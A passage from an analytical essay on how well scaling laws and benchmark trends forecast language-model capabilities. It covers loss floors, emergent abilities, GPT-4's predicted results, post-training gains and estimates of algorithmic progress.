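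Measured in nats, the next drop in loss is between the two earlier drops in size under the GPT-3 fit, and the smallest of the three under the Chinchilla fit. Under the Chinchilla fit, the typical probability of the correct token rises from 10.2% for GPT-2 to 13.6% for GPT-3, 14.9% for the best models of 2023 and 15.8% for those of 2028, and no amount of compute could raise it above 16.2%.

### Proportional or absolute?

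Kaplan and colleagues gave a reason to measure the loss by its distance from the floor. If a string of random tokens were added to every training text, the loss would rise by a constant that no model could remove, but models would learn just as much about language as before. The same improvement would then be a smaller percentage of the total loss. The distance from the floor is the better measure because the added noise doesn't change it. The researchers added that even a small decrease in this distance might mean a considerable improvement in quality.

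A drop of 0.06 nats is not necessarily trivial. The corrected formula puts Chinchilla's loss only 0.026 nats below Gopher's, but Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. The models also differed slightly in other ways, such as the method for updating parameters. Whether loss predicts ability in general is a separate question.

The trouble with the proportional measure is that nobody can observe the floor. Researchers infer it from how the curve bends, and a higher floor makes the remaining loss fall faster. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* shows this with a single set of models. With no floor, the fitted exponent was 0.044. When the fit included a floor, it came out at 0.99 nats and the exponent rose to 0.065. Applied to a thousandfold increase in compute, different fits give very different proportional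 falls:

| Fit | Floor (nats) | Exponent for compute | Fall in loss above the floor, for 1000x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | none | 0.048 | 28% |
| *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* | 0.99 | 0.065 | 36% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.155 | 66% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.178 | 71% |

The groups used different texts and split them into tokens differently, so their floors need not agree. But the claim that the next jump removes 71% of the reducible loss depends heavily on a floor of 1.82 nats. Besiroglu and colleagues give that floor a standard error of 0.03, which is more than the reducible loss of 0.025 that their formula leaves for the models of 2028. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that changing only the random starting point of training shifts the loss by about 0.02. With uncertainties this large, we can hardly use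 the formula to distinguish a very good model from a perfect one.

The absolute drop does not depend directly on the floor, which cancels out when one loss is subtracted from the other, but it still varies with the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, unrounded, give a drop of 0.09 nats for the thousandfold increase in compute, nearly 50% more than the corrected constants give.

### Fresh text, and the same text again

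All the Chinchilla figures assume that developers have enough new text to keep the best split of compute between model size and training data. For the largest models of 2028, the corrected formula gives about 14 trillion parameters and 190 trillion tokens, more than 600 times the number of tokens GPT-3 processed in training. Hoffmann and colleagues' projection is similar, at 216 trillion tokens for a model of 10 trillion parameters. They also saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high budgets than their power law predicts. If so, the models would be smaller and need even more text.

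Much of the gain depends on the new text. The best models of 2023 would ideally train on 6.7 trillion tokens, according to the corrected formula. If developers kept to that amount and spent the whole thousandfold increase in compute on a bigger model, the reducible loss would fall from 0.087 to 0.047 instead of 0.025. Even an infinitely large model couldn't get below 0.042, because the limited text accounts for that much of the loss.

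Developers can also train on the same text several times. Hoffmann and colleagues trained each of their models on less than one full pass through their text, so their formula cannot predict the effect of repetition. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured that effect with more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters, some trained on as many as 1,500 passes through their text. A model of 8.7 billion parameters trained on four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on a single pass over 178 billion.

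They summed up the results by replacing D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. When R is small, repeated text is worth almost as much as new text. As R grows, D′ levels off at 16 times U, so no amount of repetition can make a text worth more than 16 times its length in new text.

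If OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 10 billion tokens 14 times over, the 140 billion tokens it processed were worth about 97 billion fresh ones. With 42 passes, as Thomas calculated, 420 billion tokens would have been worth only 150 billion fresh ones. Uncertainty about the number of passes therefore affects estimates of GPT-2's loss much less than estimates of its compute.

The models of 2028 would need 29 passes through 6.7 trillion tokens to reach 190 trillion, which by the formula would be worth about 91 trillion fresh tokens. The reducible loss would then be 0.029 at best, close to the ideal 0.025. The actual loss would be higher, because Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding parameters beyond what the fresh text justifies loses value even faster than repeating text. They recommend putting more of the extra compute into repetition than into size. Their formula also leaves out the harm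 that too much repetition can do. Some models that made 44 passes through their text got worse midway through training.

*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) extends the study of repeated training data to models that do not write text strictly from left to right. It starts from the premise that training compute grows exponentially while the web grows only linearly, so data becomes the limit in the long run.

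### Extrapolating far beyond the data

The laws also assume that developers keep the same kind of model and the same mix of training text. Small design changes matter little. Kaplan and colleagues found that varying the ratio of a transformer's width to its depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected loss. The text matters more. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding that models trained on better text do best with fewer tokens per parameter. A formula fitted to one mix of text therefore won't give the right loss for another, or the right split of compute between parameters and tokens. It also describes only pretraining, so it leaves out any gains from post-training.

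The extrapolation is also very long. The models projected for 2028 would take about five million times as much compute as the largest budget in Hoffmann and colleagues' fixed-compute experiments, which was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and 27,000 times as much as Chinchilla, the large-scale test. The laws have held over long extrapolations before, including the two orders of magnitude that GPT-3 added, but nobody has a theory of how far they hold. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that without one "it's difficult to determine in what circumstances they can be trusted". The textbook-style *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats a scaling law as a local description of data, whose slope can change when conditions do.

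A scaling law can fit existing training runs closely and still be much less accurate far outside the range it was fitted to. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with an alternative that combines the effects of parameters and data differently. On one large set of training runs, the Chinchilla formula accounts for 99.5% of the variation in loss and the alternative for 99.8%. The Chinchilla formula's errors are about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it, and the alternative's errors there are only slightly smaller. When both are fitted to a sparser selection of the same runs, the Chinchilla formula still accounts for 95% of the variation, but its errors far outside the range are six times those of the alternative.

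Researchers' choices also affect the prediction. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that the fitted relation between loss and compute depends on the range of compute and the training runs included. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in the formula, training set-up and fitting procedure can lead to quite different conclusions, and that many papers leave out details needed to check their results.

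The finding that parameters and text should grow at roughly the same rate has held up better than the constants, and Besiroglu and colleagues report that other groups have replicated it. A rule for dividing a compute budget can be good even when the estimate of the resulting loss is poor, because the division depends on how α and β compare, while the loss depends on all five constants.

Some evidence suggests that returns diminish faster than a single power law predicts. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* found that two slopes fitted its data better than one, with a steep slope for small amounts of compute (an exponent of about 0.115) and a shallow slope for large amounts (about 0.032). If the shallow slope continued, a thousandfold increase in compute would lower the loss by about 20%, compared with 28% by the GPT-3 fit. However, a fit with two slopes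 can follow the data more closely because it has more adjustable parameters, and a loss that gradually approached a floor would look much the same over a limited range.

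## From lower prediction loss to better task performance

An accurate forecast of a model's loss is not enough to predict what the model will be able to do. Loss is an average over every token in a test text, and most tokens have little to do with any particular task. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. If a model goes from giving these answers a 10% probability to giving them 90%, its loss on them falls by 2.2 nats, but its average loss falls by only 0.0002 nats, about a hundredth of the shift that a different random starting point can cause. A model could therefore learn to add without any visible change in its loss curve.

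Researchers call the tasks people care about, such as answering exam questions or writing code, downstream tasks. In an online debate in 2021, Gwern objected that nobody knew how to predict performance on these tasks from perplexity. He argued that nobody could tell from the losses alone that a model scoring 0.80 bits per character on Penn Tree Bank would be useful, one at 0.90 largely useless, and one at 0.95 a joke. People who extended the curve could not say at what loss a model would learn from examples in its prompt, write programs or break into computers, or how much money the next drop of 0.01 would earn. In his view, people can draw a clear conclusion from perplexity only when a model has already reached human level.

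Others replied that researchers do study how perplexity relates to particular tasks. They pointed to a Google chatbot whose answers got better human ratings almost linearly as perplexity fell. They also wanted a bet, and asked anyone who expected sudden jumps to name one in advance. The chatbot result shows that the link can be simple for one measure of quality, but it doesn't help with the other items on Gwern's list.

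### Abilities that appeared suddenly

Anthropic researchers had described the problem a year before the footnote. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022), which Amodei, Kaplan and Brown co-wrote, distinguished general performance from specific abilities. General performance improves smoothly, because loss falls predictably and scores on many tasks tend to rise on average as it falls, but a specific ability can appear abruptly. For example, every GPT-3 model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the full model got 80%.

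Gopher's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, also rose abruptly with model size. All versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, where guessing gives 25%, while the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that a model's overall loss is easier to predict than its performance on a particular task, just as seasonal average temperatures are easier to predict than the temperature on a given day. They did not know when or why the abrupt gains occur.

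Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of such cases. They defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a chart, performance stays close to random guessing up to some amount of compute and then rises well above it. Some of their cases:

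| Ability | Model | Training compute at which it appeared (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Maths word problems, with the reasoning written out | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU exam questions | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
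| Truthful answers to questions chosen to trip up GPT-3 | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last row is the test on which GPT-3 had done no better than guessing. Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's design or training objective was to blame, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the ordinary left-to-right design, and greater scale was enough to improve the result. Its 62-billion-parameter version, with about as much compute as GPT-3, did not solve the task either, but the 540-billion-parameter version, with about ten times as much, did clearly better than chance.

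Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower these thresholds. A model can also cross a threshold and still do badly, as GPT-3 did when it scored 8% on addition. They also listed dozens of tasks in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests, on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models remained at chance. If abilities emerge in this way, a model with a thousand times more compute might do things that no smaller model shows any sign of doing. That is a reason to take the footnote's large jump seriously, but it also means nobody can predict from smaller models what the new abilities will be.

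### The dispute over metrics

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that much of the suddenness comes from how researchers score answers. If a ten-token answer earns credit only when every token is right, and each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, then the answer earns credit with probability p¹⁰. When per-token accuracy rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the exact-match rate rises from 11% to 60%, while the average number of wrong tokens falls steadily from 2 to 0.5.

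The next table uses an invented task where the loss per token halves each time compute grows tenfold. The probability of getting one token right is e^(−loss).

| Compute | Loss per token | One token right | All ten tokens right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 1.6 | 20% | 0.00001% | 8.0 |
| 10x | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% | 5.5 |
| 100x | 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% | 3.3 |
| 1000x | 0.2 | 82% | 14% | 1.8 |
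| 10,000x | 0.1 | 90% | 37% | 1.0 |
| 100,000x | 0.05 | 95% | 61% | 0.5 |

Loss follows a perfect power law here, but anyone scoring only complete answers would see no correct ones for two orders of magnitude, almost none from the third model, and then a steep rise. The size of the test also matters, because with 100 questions the smallest score above zero is 1%, so the first two models would almost certainly score zero.

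Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they counted the edits needed to correct each answer, the sudden gains became gradual. When they kept exact match but generated many more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, they found that over 92% of the cases that others had labelled emergent occurred under just two scoring rules, exact match and a rule that gives full credit if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option and none otherwise. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

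The same arithmetic takes much of the drama out of GPT-3's three-digit addition. Treating each answer as three independent digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracies of 22%, 43% and 93%. Between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, the score on whole answers grew tenfold, while accuracy per digit only about doubled. (The real sums often have four digits, and GPT-3's tokens are not single digits, so these are rough figures.)

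The metric argument explains how a steady improvement can look sudden. It doesn't explain why accuracy on a given task improves at the rate it does, and it can't be used to predict that rate. The formula requires the loss on the task itself, which a scaling law for general text does not provide. Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that as small models grew, they assigned more probability to the right answers even while their scores stayed flat. They noted that this still did not let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise sharply.

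Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models saved partway through training on MMLU and C-Eval, another exam benchmark. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score all began to improve only once pretraining loss had dropped below a certain level, and the paper concludes that continuous metrics cannot remove this tipping point. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes on several continuous measures at once, including the length of the words a model produces, but such statistics don't directly measure abilities that people would pay for.

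All-or-nothing scoring is often the right way to judge useful work, too. A program with one wrong token may not run. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a hundred steps without error only 0.6% of the time. At 99% accuracy per step, that rises to 37%, and at 99.9% it rises to 90%. For an employer, the change from 95% to 99.9% could turn a novelty into a model that can do the job, even if accuracy per step improves smoothly.

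Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper, did not accept that emergence was a mirage. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, he maintained that such abilities are hard to predict from smaller models and that further scaling should bring more of them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested. For forecasting, though, the suddenness matters less than whether anyone can predict the gains, and several groups have tried.

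### OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4

The most impressive attempt came out within a week of Anthropic's footnote. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts made from much smaller models trained with the same methods. To predict the loss, OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after the main run began, without partial results. GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's internal code was very close to the prediction.

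The other forecast was about HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short Python programs. Here the small models had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI did not extrapolate the plain share of problems solved. It took the pass rate on each problem (the share of a model's attempts that work), averaged the negative logarithms of these rates, and found that the average fell roughly as a power law:

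−E[log(pass rate)] = α × C^(−k)

C is training compute, and α and k are fitted constants. As in the ten-token example, the logarithm turns a score that rises in a steep curve into a quantity that changes steadily.

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them, and registered its predictions for GPT-4 before training finished. It published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The other forecasts were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

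A thousandfold extrapolation is as long as the one in the footnote, so this is the best available evidence that forecasts of ability can reach that far. But the test favoured the method, because OpenAI used only problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once, given enough attempts. It left out the others because very low pass rates are hard or impossible to estimate. OpenAI assumed that the relation also held for those problems, but couldn't check. The method can forecast how fast a weak ability becomes a strong one, but it can't forecast an ability that the small models don't show at all.

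The same report includes a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which extrapolating from earlier models would have wrongly predicted a lower score for GPT-4. It asks whether a bet was wise given the odds, in cases where the outcome suggests otherwise, and it came from a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Accuracy had fallen with size among OpenAI's earlier models, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI presented this as evidence that some capabilities remain hard to predict.

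GPT-4's exam results were just as uneven. OpenAI estimated that its previous model, GPT-3.5, would place around the 10th percentile of human candidates on the US bar exam, and GPT-4 around the 90th. On a secondary-school English literature exam, both models placed between the 8th and 22nd percentiles. OpenAI's report gives no advance forecast for either exam, and no one could have predicted from the two loss figures which score would rise.

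### One scale for many tests

Few researchers can afford to train a series of models up to GPT-4's size, and results from different developers are hard to combine because some get more out of their compute than others. Earlier work by Finnveden and Owen had extrapolated benchmark scores with straight lines and S-shaped curves. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto added a step between compute and scores. They collected the results of 77 public models from 21 families on eight standard tests, then used a statistical technique called principal component analysis to look for a few underlying scales that would account for most of the differences in results. A single scale accounted for nearly 80%. It behaved like a weighted average of all the tests, so they called it general capability. Adding two more scales,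 for reasoning and programming, raised the share to about 97%.

Their forecasts then take two steps:

- **From compute to capability:** S = θ × log C + ν, where S is a model's position on a capability scale, and θ and ν differ from one family of models to another.
- **From capability to a task:** the score on a new task follows an S-shaped curve in S, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches its maximum.

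Within each family, general capability rose almost exactly in line with the logarithm of compute. Ruan and colleagues used only models weaker than Llama-2 7B, a small model from Meta, to predict how larger models would do on several supposedly emergent tasks. Performance on these tasks followed smooth S-curves. They also used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to accurately predict how well GPT-4 would act as an agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks in several steps. These results support the idea that broad ability grows steadily with each tenfold increase in compute.

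The results also show that the gain from an OOM of compute varies widely between model families. Tenfold more compute raised the Llama-2 models' score on the general scale by 0.52, but raised the score of OPT, an earlier family from Meta, by only 0.13. This may be partly because the two families cover different ranges of compute. Still, counting OOMs is enough to forecast ability only if future models convert compute into ability about as well as the models behind the trend.

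It is also uncertain what the general scale measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, argues that it is largely a stand-in for model size. If so, its smooth relation to compute is unsurprising and is weaker evidence of ability than the name suggests. A statistical model that separates size from capability predicted scores on tests left out of the fitting more accurately. Researchers have still gone on building common scales, because individual tests soon become too easy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models and tests on a single numerical scale, and its method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

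### Why single tests are hard to predict

Performance is hard to predict even on multiple-choice tests, which look like the easiest case because the model only has to choose from a short list. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found where the predictability is lost. They scored five families of models on twelve such tests and followed each question through the scoring calculation. A model first assigns a probability to the correct answer out of everything it could write. The scorer then keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. Finally, it marks the question right if the correct option has the highest probability.

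On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the unscaled probability of the correct answer was strongly correlated with compute for about 90% of questions. After the rescaling, this was true of only 40%, and marking each answer right or wrong reduced the figure further. The correlation weakens because the rescaled probability also depends on the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and the three wrong ones 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005. The correct answer has half of the total, and the model gets the question right. A larger model might give the correct answer 0.04 but a tempting wrong answer 0.05, with the other two unchanged. The correct answer's share is then 40%, and the larger model gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers too.

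Switching to the Brier score, as the mirage paper suggested, makes a curve smoother but not necessarily more predictable. Schaeffer and colleagues found in the later study that the switch does little to restore the link with compute, because the score also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options.

Other researchers try to predict task scores directly from loss rather than from compute. Several studies have found that models with the same loss tend to do equally well on a task, even if they differ in size or in the amount of training text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that this holds even when researchers randomise the model's design, as long as the mix of training data stays the same. It describes the data as determining a curve for each task, with the loss giving a model's position on that curve. However, the curves vary greatly between tasks, and some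 go down before they go up. The condition about training data is a serious limitation for the footnote, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned from different mixes of text.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. They checked whether the score on each task followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) met this test. On the other 28, scores fell as loss improved, changed direction, showed no trend, scattered too widely to be useful, or stayed flat before a sudden rise.

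Small changes in method could also reverse the conclusions. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on computer code instead of ordinary web pages, a different training dataset came out ahead on CoQA, the test of questions about a passage. On a test of common sense, one research group's results followed a clean trend while another's were irregular, though the groups had used some of the same training data.

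The 39% figure probably understates how much is predictable in large models. One of the two sets of results came from models with at most a billion parameters, and small models' scores on hard tests are mostly luck. One test seemed to have no trend only because the models were too similar in loss, and a trend appeared over a wider range of losses. The researchers also tested for only one simple curve, so a task that follows a predictable S-curve could count as irregular. But a forecaster has to know the curve's shape beforehand, and Lourie and colleagues found no rule for telling which shape a task will follow.

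*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict how a model's task scores will continue, instead of looking for one formula that fits all tasks. The network learns from the score histories of publicly available models and their losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for S-curves based on loss, and it also worked for model families and tasks it had not seen. These errors are small, but the method extends an existing record of scores, so it is of little help with an ability that no model has yet begun to show.

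Overall, researchers writing in 2026 remain cautious. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes scaling laws for downstream tasks as much noisier and less reliable than those for loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that earlier methods had not been tried on graduate-level science questions or olympiad programming, which are much closer to the work of human experts than the tests in most of these studies.

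### How far ahead task forecasts reach

The well-supported forecasts are of average scores across many tests, for models trained with ten to a hundred times as much compute as the models used to make the forecast. Averaging removes much of the irregularity of single tasks. Ruan and colleagues tested forecasts over about this range. Llama-2 7B took roughly 8 × 10²² FLOP by the 6ND rule, and the largest models in their charts took a little over 10²⁴, slightly more than one order of magnitude above it.

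OpenAI's HumanEval forecast went further, to three OOMs, but it is a single case and covered problems that small models could already sometimes solve. No one has shown how to forecast, three OOMs ahead, when a particular ability will appear. The invented ten-token task helps show why. A forecaster who has measured the first two models might be unable to tell whether tenfold compute cuts the loss by 50% or by 40%. For the next model, the two assumptions give scores of 1.8% and 0.8%, a gap of only one percentage point. Two OOMs after that, they give 37% and 18%. Real forecasts are harder still, because the forecaster may not know that the loss on the task follows a power law.

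The averages in these studies mostly cover short questions with known answers, on which the models of the time already scored above chance, rather than the tasks that people do at work. This weakens a reply Anthropic might make, that "human-level performance" on most tasks is itself a kind of average, so surprises on single tasks should largely cancel out. There was also no trend to extend for long or difficult work on which the models of 2023 scored close to zero. Forecasts could therefore be too high or too low. In two of the clearest cases, PaLM on word meanings and GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, the larger model did better than the trend had suggested.

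## How much of the earlier jumps came from sources other than compute

Anthropic's footnote measures the earlier jumps by their compute, but between GPT-2 and Claude developers also learned to use compute more efficiently and, after GPT-3, to get more out of a model once it was pretrained. The more these changes contributed to the earlier jumps, the less a thousandfold increase in compute would achieve by itself.

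### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

GPT-3 was mostly a scaled-up version of GPT-2's design, and a statistical study supports Anthropic's view that compute accounted for most of the improvement. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a scaling law to more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and used it to divide the progress between models among four sources: more parameters, more text, better use of parameters and better use of text. Each source's share depends on which one is added first, so they averaged over all possible orders, using the Shapley value from game theory.

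Ho and colleagues attributed 57% of the improvement in text prediction between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3 to more parameters, 36% to more text and 7% to better methods. Between the same transformer and GPT-2, they attributed 5% to better methods. They did not compare GPT-2 with GPT-3 directly, but these results suggest that better methods contributed little to the improvement between them. The shares do not apply to tasks other than text prediction.

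### What else changed between GPT-3 and Claude

The second jump had more causes, including a better split of compute between parameters and text, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. Ho and colleagues calculate that the new split cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 2 to 4 in the largest models of the time. The reduction for GPT-3 would have been smaller, about 1.7x by the corrected Chinchilla formula, because OpenAI had trained it on more text than Kaplan and colleagues recommended. Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, just as the new split was published, so it may have come too late for that model, though not for the other leading models of 2023.

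Two more changes came from post-training. A pretrained model only continues a text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. In instruction tuning, developers train it further on examples of requests with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people then compare several answers to the same request. Developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and adjust the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly.

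Chain-of-thought prompting, the other new method, needs no training. The user puts a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model then writes out its own steps before answering. This helps with multi-step arithmetic and logic puzzles, but the model may have to write ten times as much text.

OpenAI used instruction tuning and RLHF to turn GPT-3 models of several sizes into InstructGPT. Human raters preferred the answers of the tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, even though the larger model had taken more than 130 times as much compute to pretrain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the tuning took about 0.3% as much compute as pretraining.

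### Post-training gains, converted into compute

Davidson and colleagues compared methods like these by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to raise training compute to get the same improvement without the method. If a model with the method does as well as one without it that was trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5. They worked from published results and ran no experiments, so many of their figures are only lower bounds. Most of the methods they examined had a gain above 5 on at least some tests.

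| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning and RLHF (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 in raters' preferences, over 130 on three tests, none on many others | 0.3% of training compute |
| Chain of thought | About 9 on two sets of maths word problems, less on other maths tests | Up to 10x the compute per answer |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on SuperGLUE, about 2 on two other tests | 5x to 50x the compute per answer |
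| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on maths word problems | 0.05% of training compute, and 200x the compute per answer |
| Training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on factual and maths questions, none on translation | 0.1% of training compute |

The figure of 3,900 is the product of a gain of 30 from instruction tuning and one of 130 from RLHF. Davidson and colleagues consider it too optimistic, because RLHF trains a model to please raters and the test then measures which answers raters like. They also point out that a compute-equivalent gain can be large because extra compute hardly helps with a task, rather than because the method helps a lot. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes a similar problem in image recognition. Better methods look unimportant if researchers set an easy standard, because early designs soon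 reach it with more compute. Methods seem to explain almost everything if the standard is hard, because early designs might need arbitrarily large amounts of compute to reach it.

The importance of compute in the jump from GPT-3 to Claude therefore depends on how one judges the models. For someone who wanted a helpful assistant, post-training may well have mattered more than the footnote's 50x in compute. For someone who looked at standard language tests, it may have mattered little. Anthropic's staff, comparing Claude with the original GPT-3, saw both effects at once. (Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, later called gains of this kind "unhobbling".)

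### Effective compute

Better pretraining methods reach the same loss with less compute. Researchers account for this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over a fixed older method. For example, if a model trained with new methods on 10²⁴ FLOP reaches the same loss as one trained with the old methods on 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, its effective compute is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

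The direct way to measure the gain is to train old and new designs and count the operations each needs. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition in 2020 and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a leading model of 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44 in seven years. Efficiency had therefore doubled about every 16 months.

For language models, Ho and colleagues instead inferred the gain from published results. They took the Chinchilla formula without its floor and let the value of each parameter and token grow with time:

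L = A/N′^α + B/D′^β, where N′ = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)) and D′ = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. N′ and D′ are the effective numbers of parameters and tokens, and g and h are the rates at which better methods increase them. Since compute is about 6ND, better methods raise effective compute at the rate g + h.

Their fit has effective compute doubling every 8.4 months through better methods alone, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is 2.7x a year (range 1.8x to 6.3x), usually rounded to 3x. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend gives a gain of about 22,000x, or 4.3 OOMs, while physical compute grew about a millionfold, or 6 OOMs. By this estimate, physical compute provided nearly 60% of the growth in effective compute, measured in OOMs.

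However, methods and compute improved together, so their effects are hard to separate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by an author of the 2024 study, accepts this as a serious weakness. It reports researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower, and gives a wider interval of 1.5x to 64x a year, based on updated data. The 2024 study also excludes post-training. Its measure of "algorithmic progress" includes better data, because it cannot separate better text from better use of text.

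### Why the estimates range from 3x to 60x a year

Several other estimates are close to 3x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists another study that found about 3x and a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei of about 4x. Two papers from December 2025 found higher rates by measuring something other than loss.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a fixed capability score by a factor of about 6 each year. They based the score on 38 benchmarks and assumed that it equals k × log F + b, where F is training compute, k is the effect of compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, since models of the same generation share methods and data but differ in compute. The average value of k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose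 by 0.297 a year, which gives an annual factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

The result depends heavily on k. The rate is about 4x a year with the value from Llama 2 and about 20x with the value from Llama 3.1. The Llama 3.1 models gained less from extra compute than the others, so an estimate based on them attributes more of the overall progress to better methods. Ho and colleagues could not find out why these models differed and were more suspicious of this estimate. Allowing for all the uncertainty, they give a range of 1x to 50x.

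The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing model falls. For each level of a benchmark index, it tracks the least training compute that had been enough to reach that level by a given date. The median rate for models from 2023 to 2025 was 16x a year, and an average with subjective weights was about 60x. The rates for individual levels ranged from 2x to about 30,000x a year, often based on only a few models. The post forecasts about 20x over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

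Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can make catching up much faster than progress at the frontier. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Developers still have to train the larger model first, and distillation does not help the largest models surpass it. In the discussion of the full post, a critic added that newer models may do well partly because developers target the benchmarks or because test questions leak into the training text.

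| Estimate | Rate per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 3x | Fall in the compute needed for a fixed loss, in pretraining |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | About 6x | Fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability score, based on leading models |
| MIRI, 2025 | 16x to 60x | Fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model's benchmark score, including distillation and post-training |

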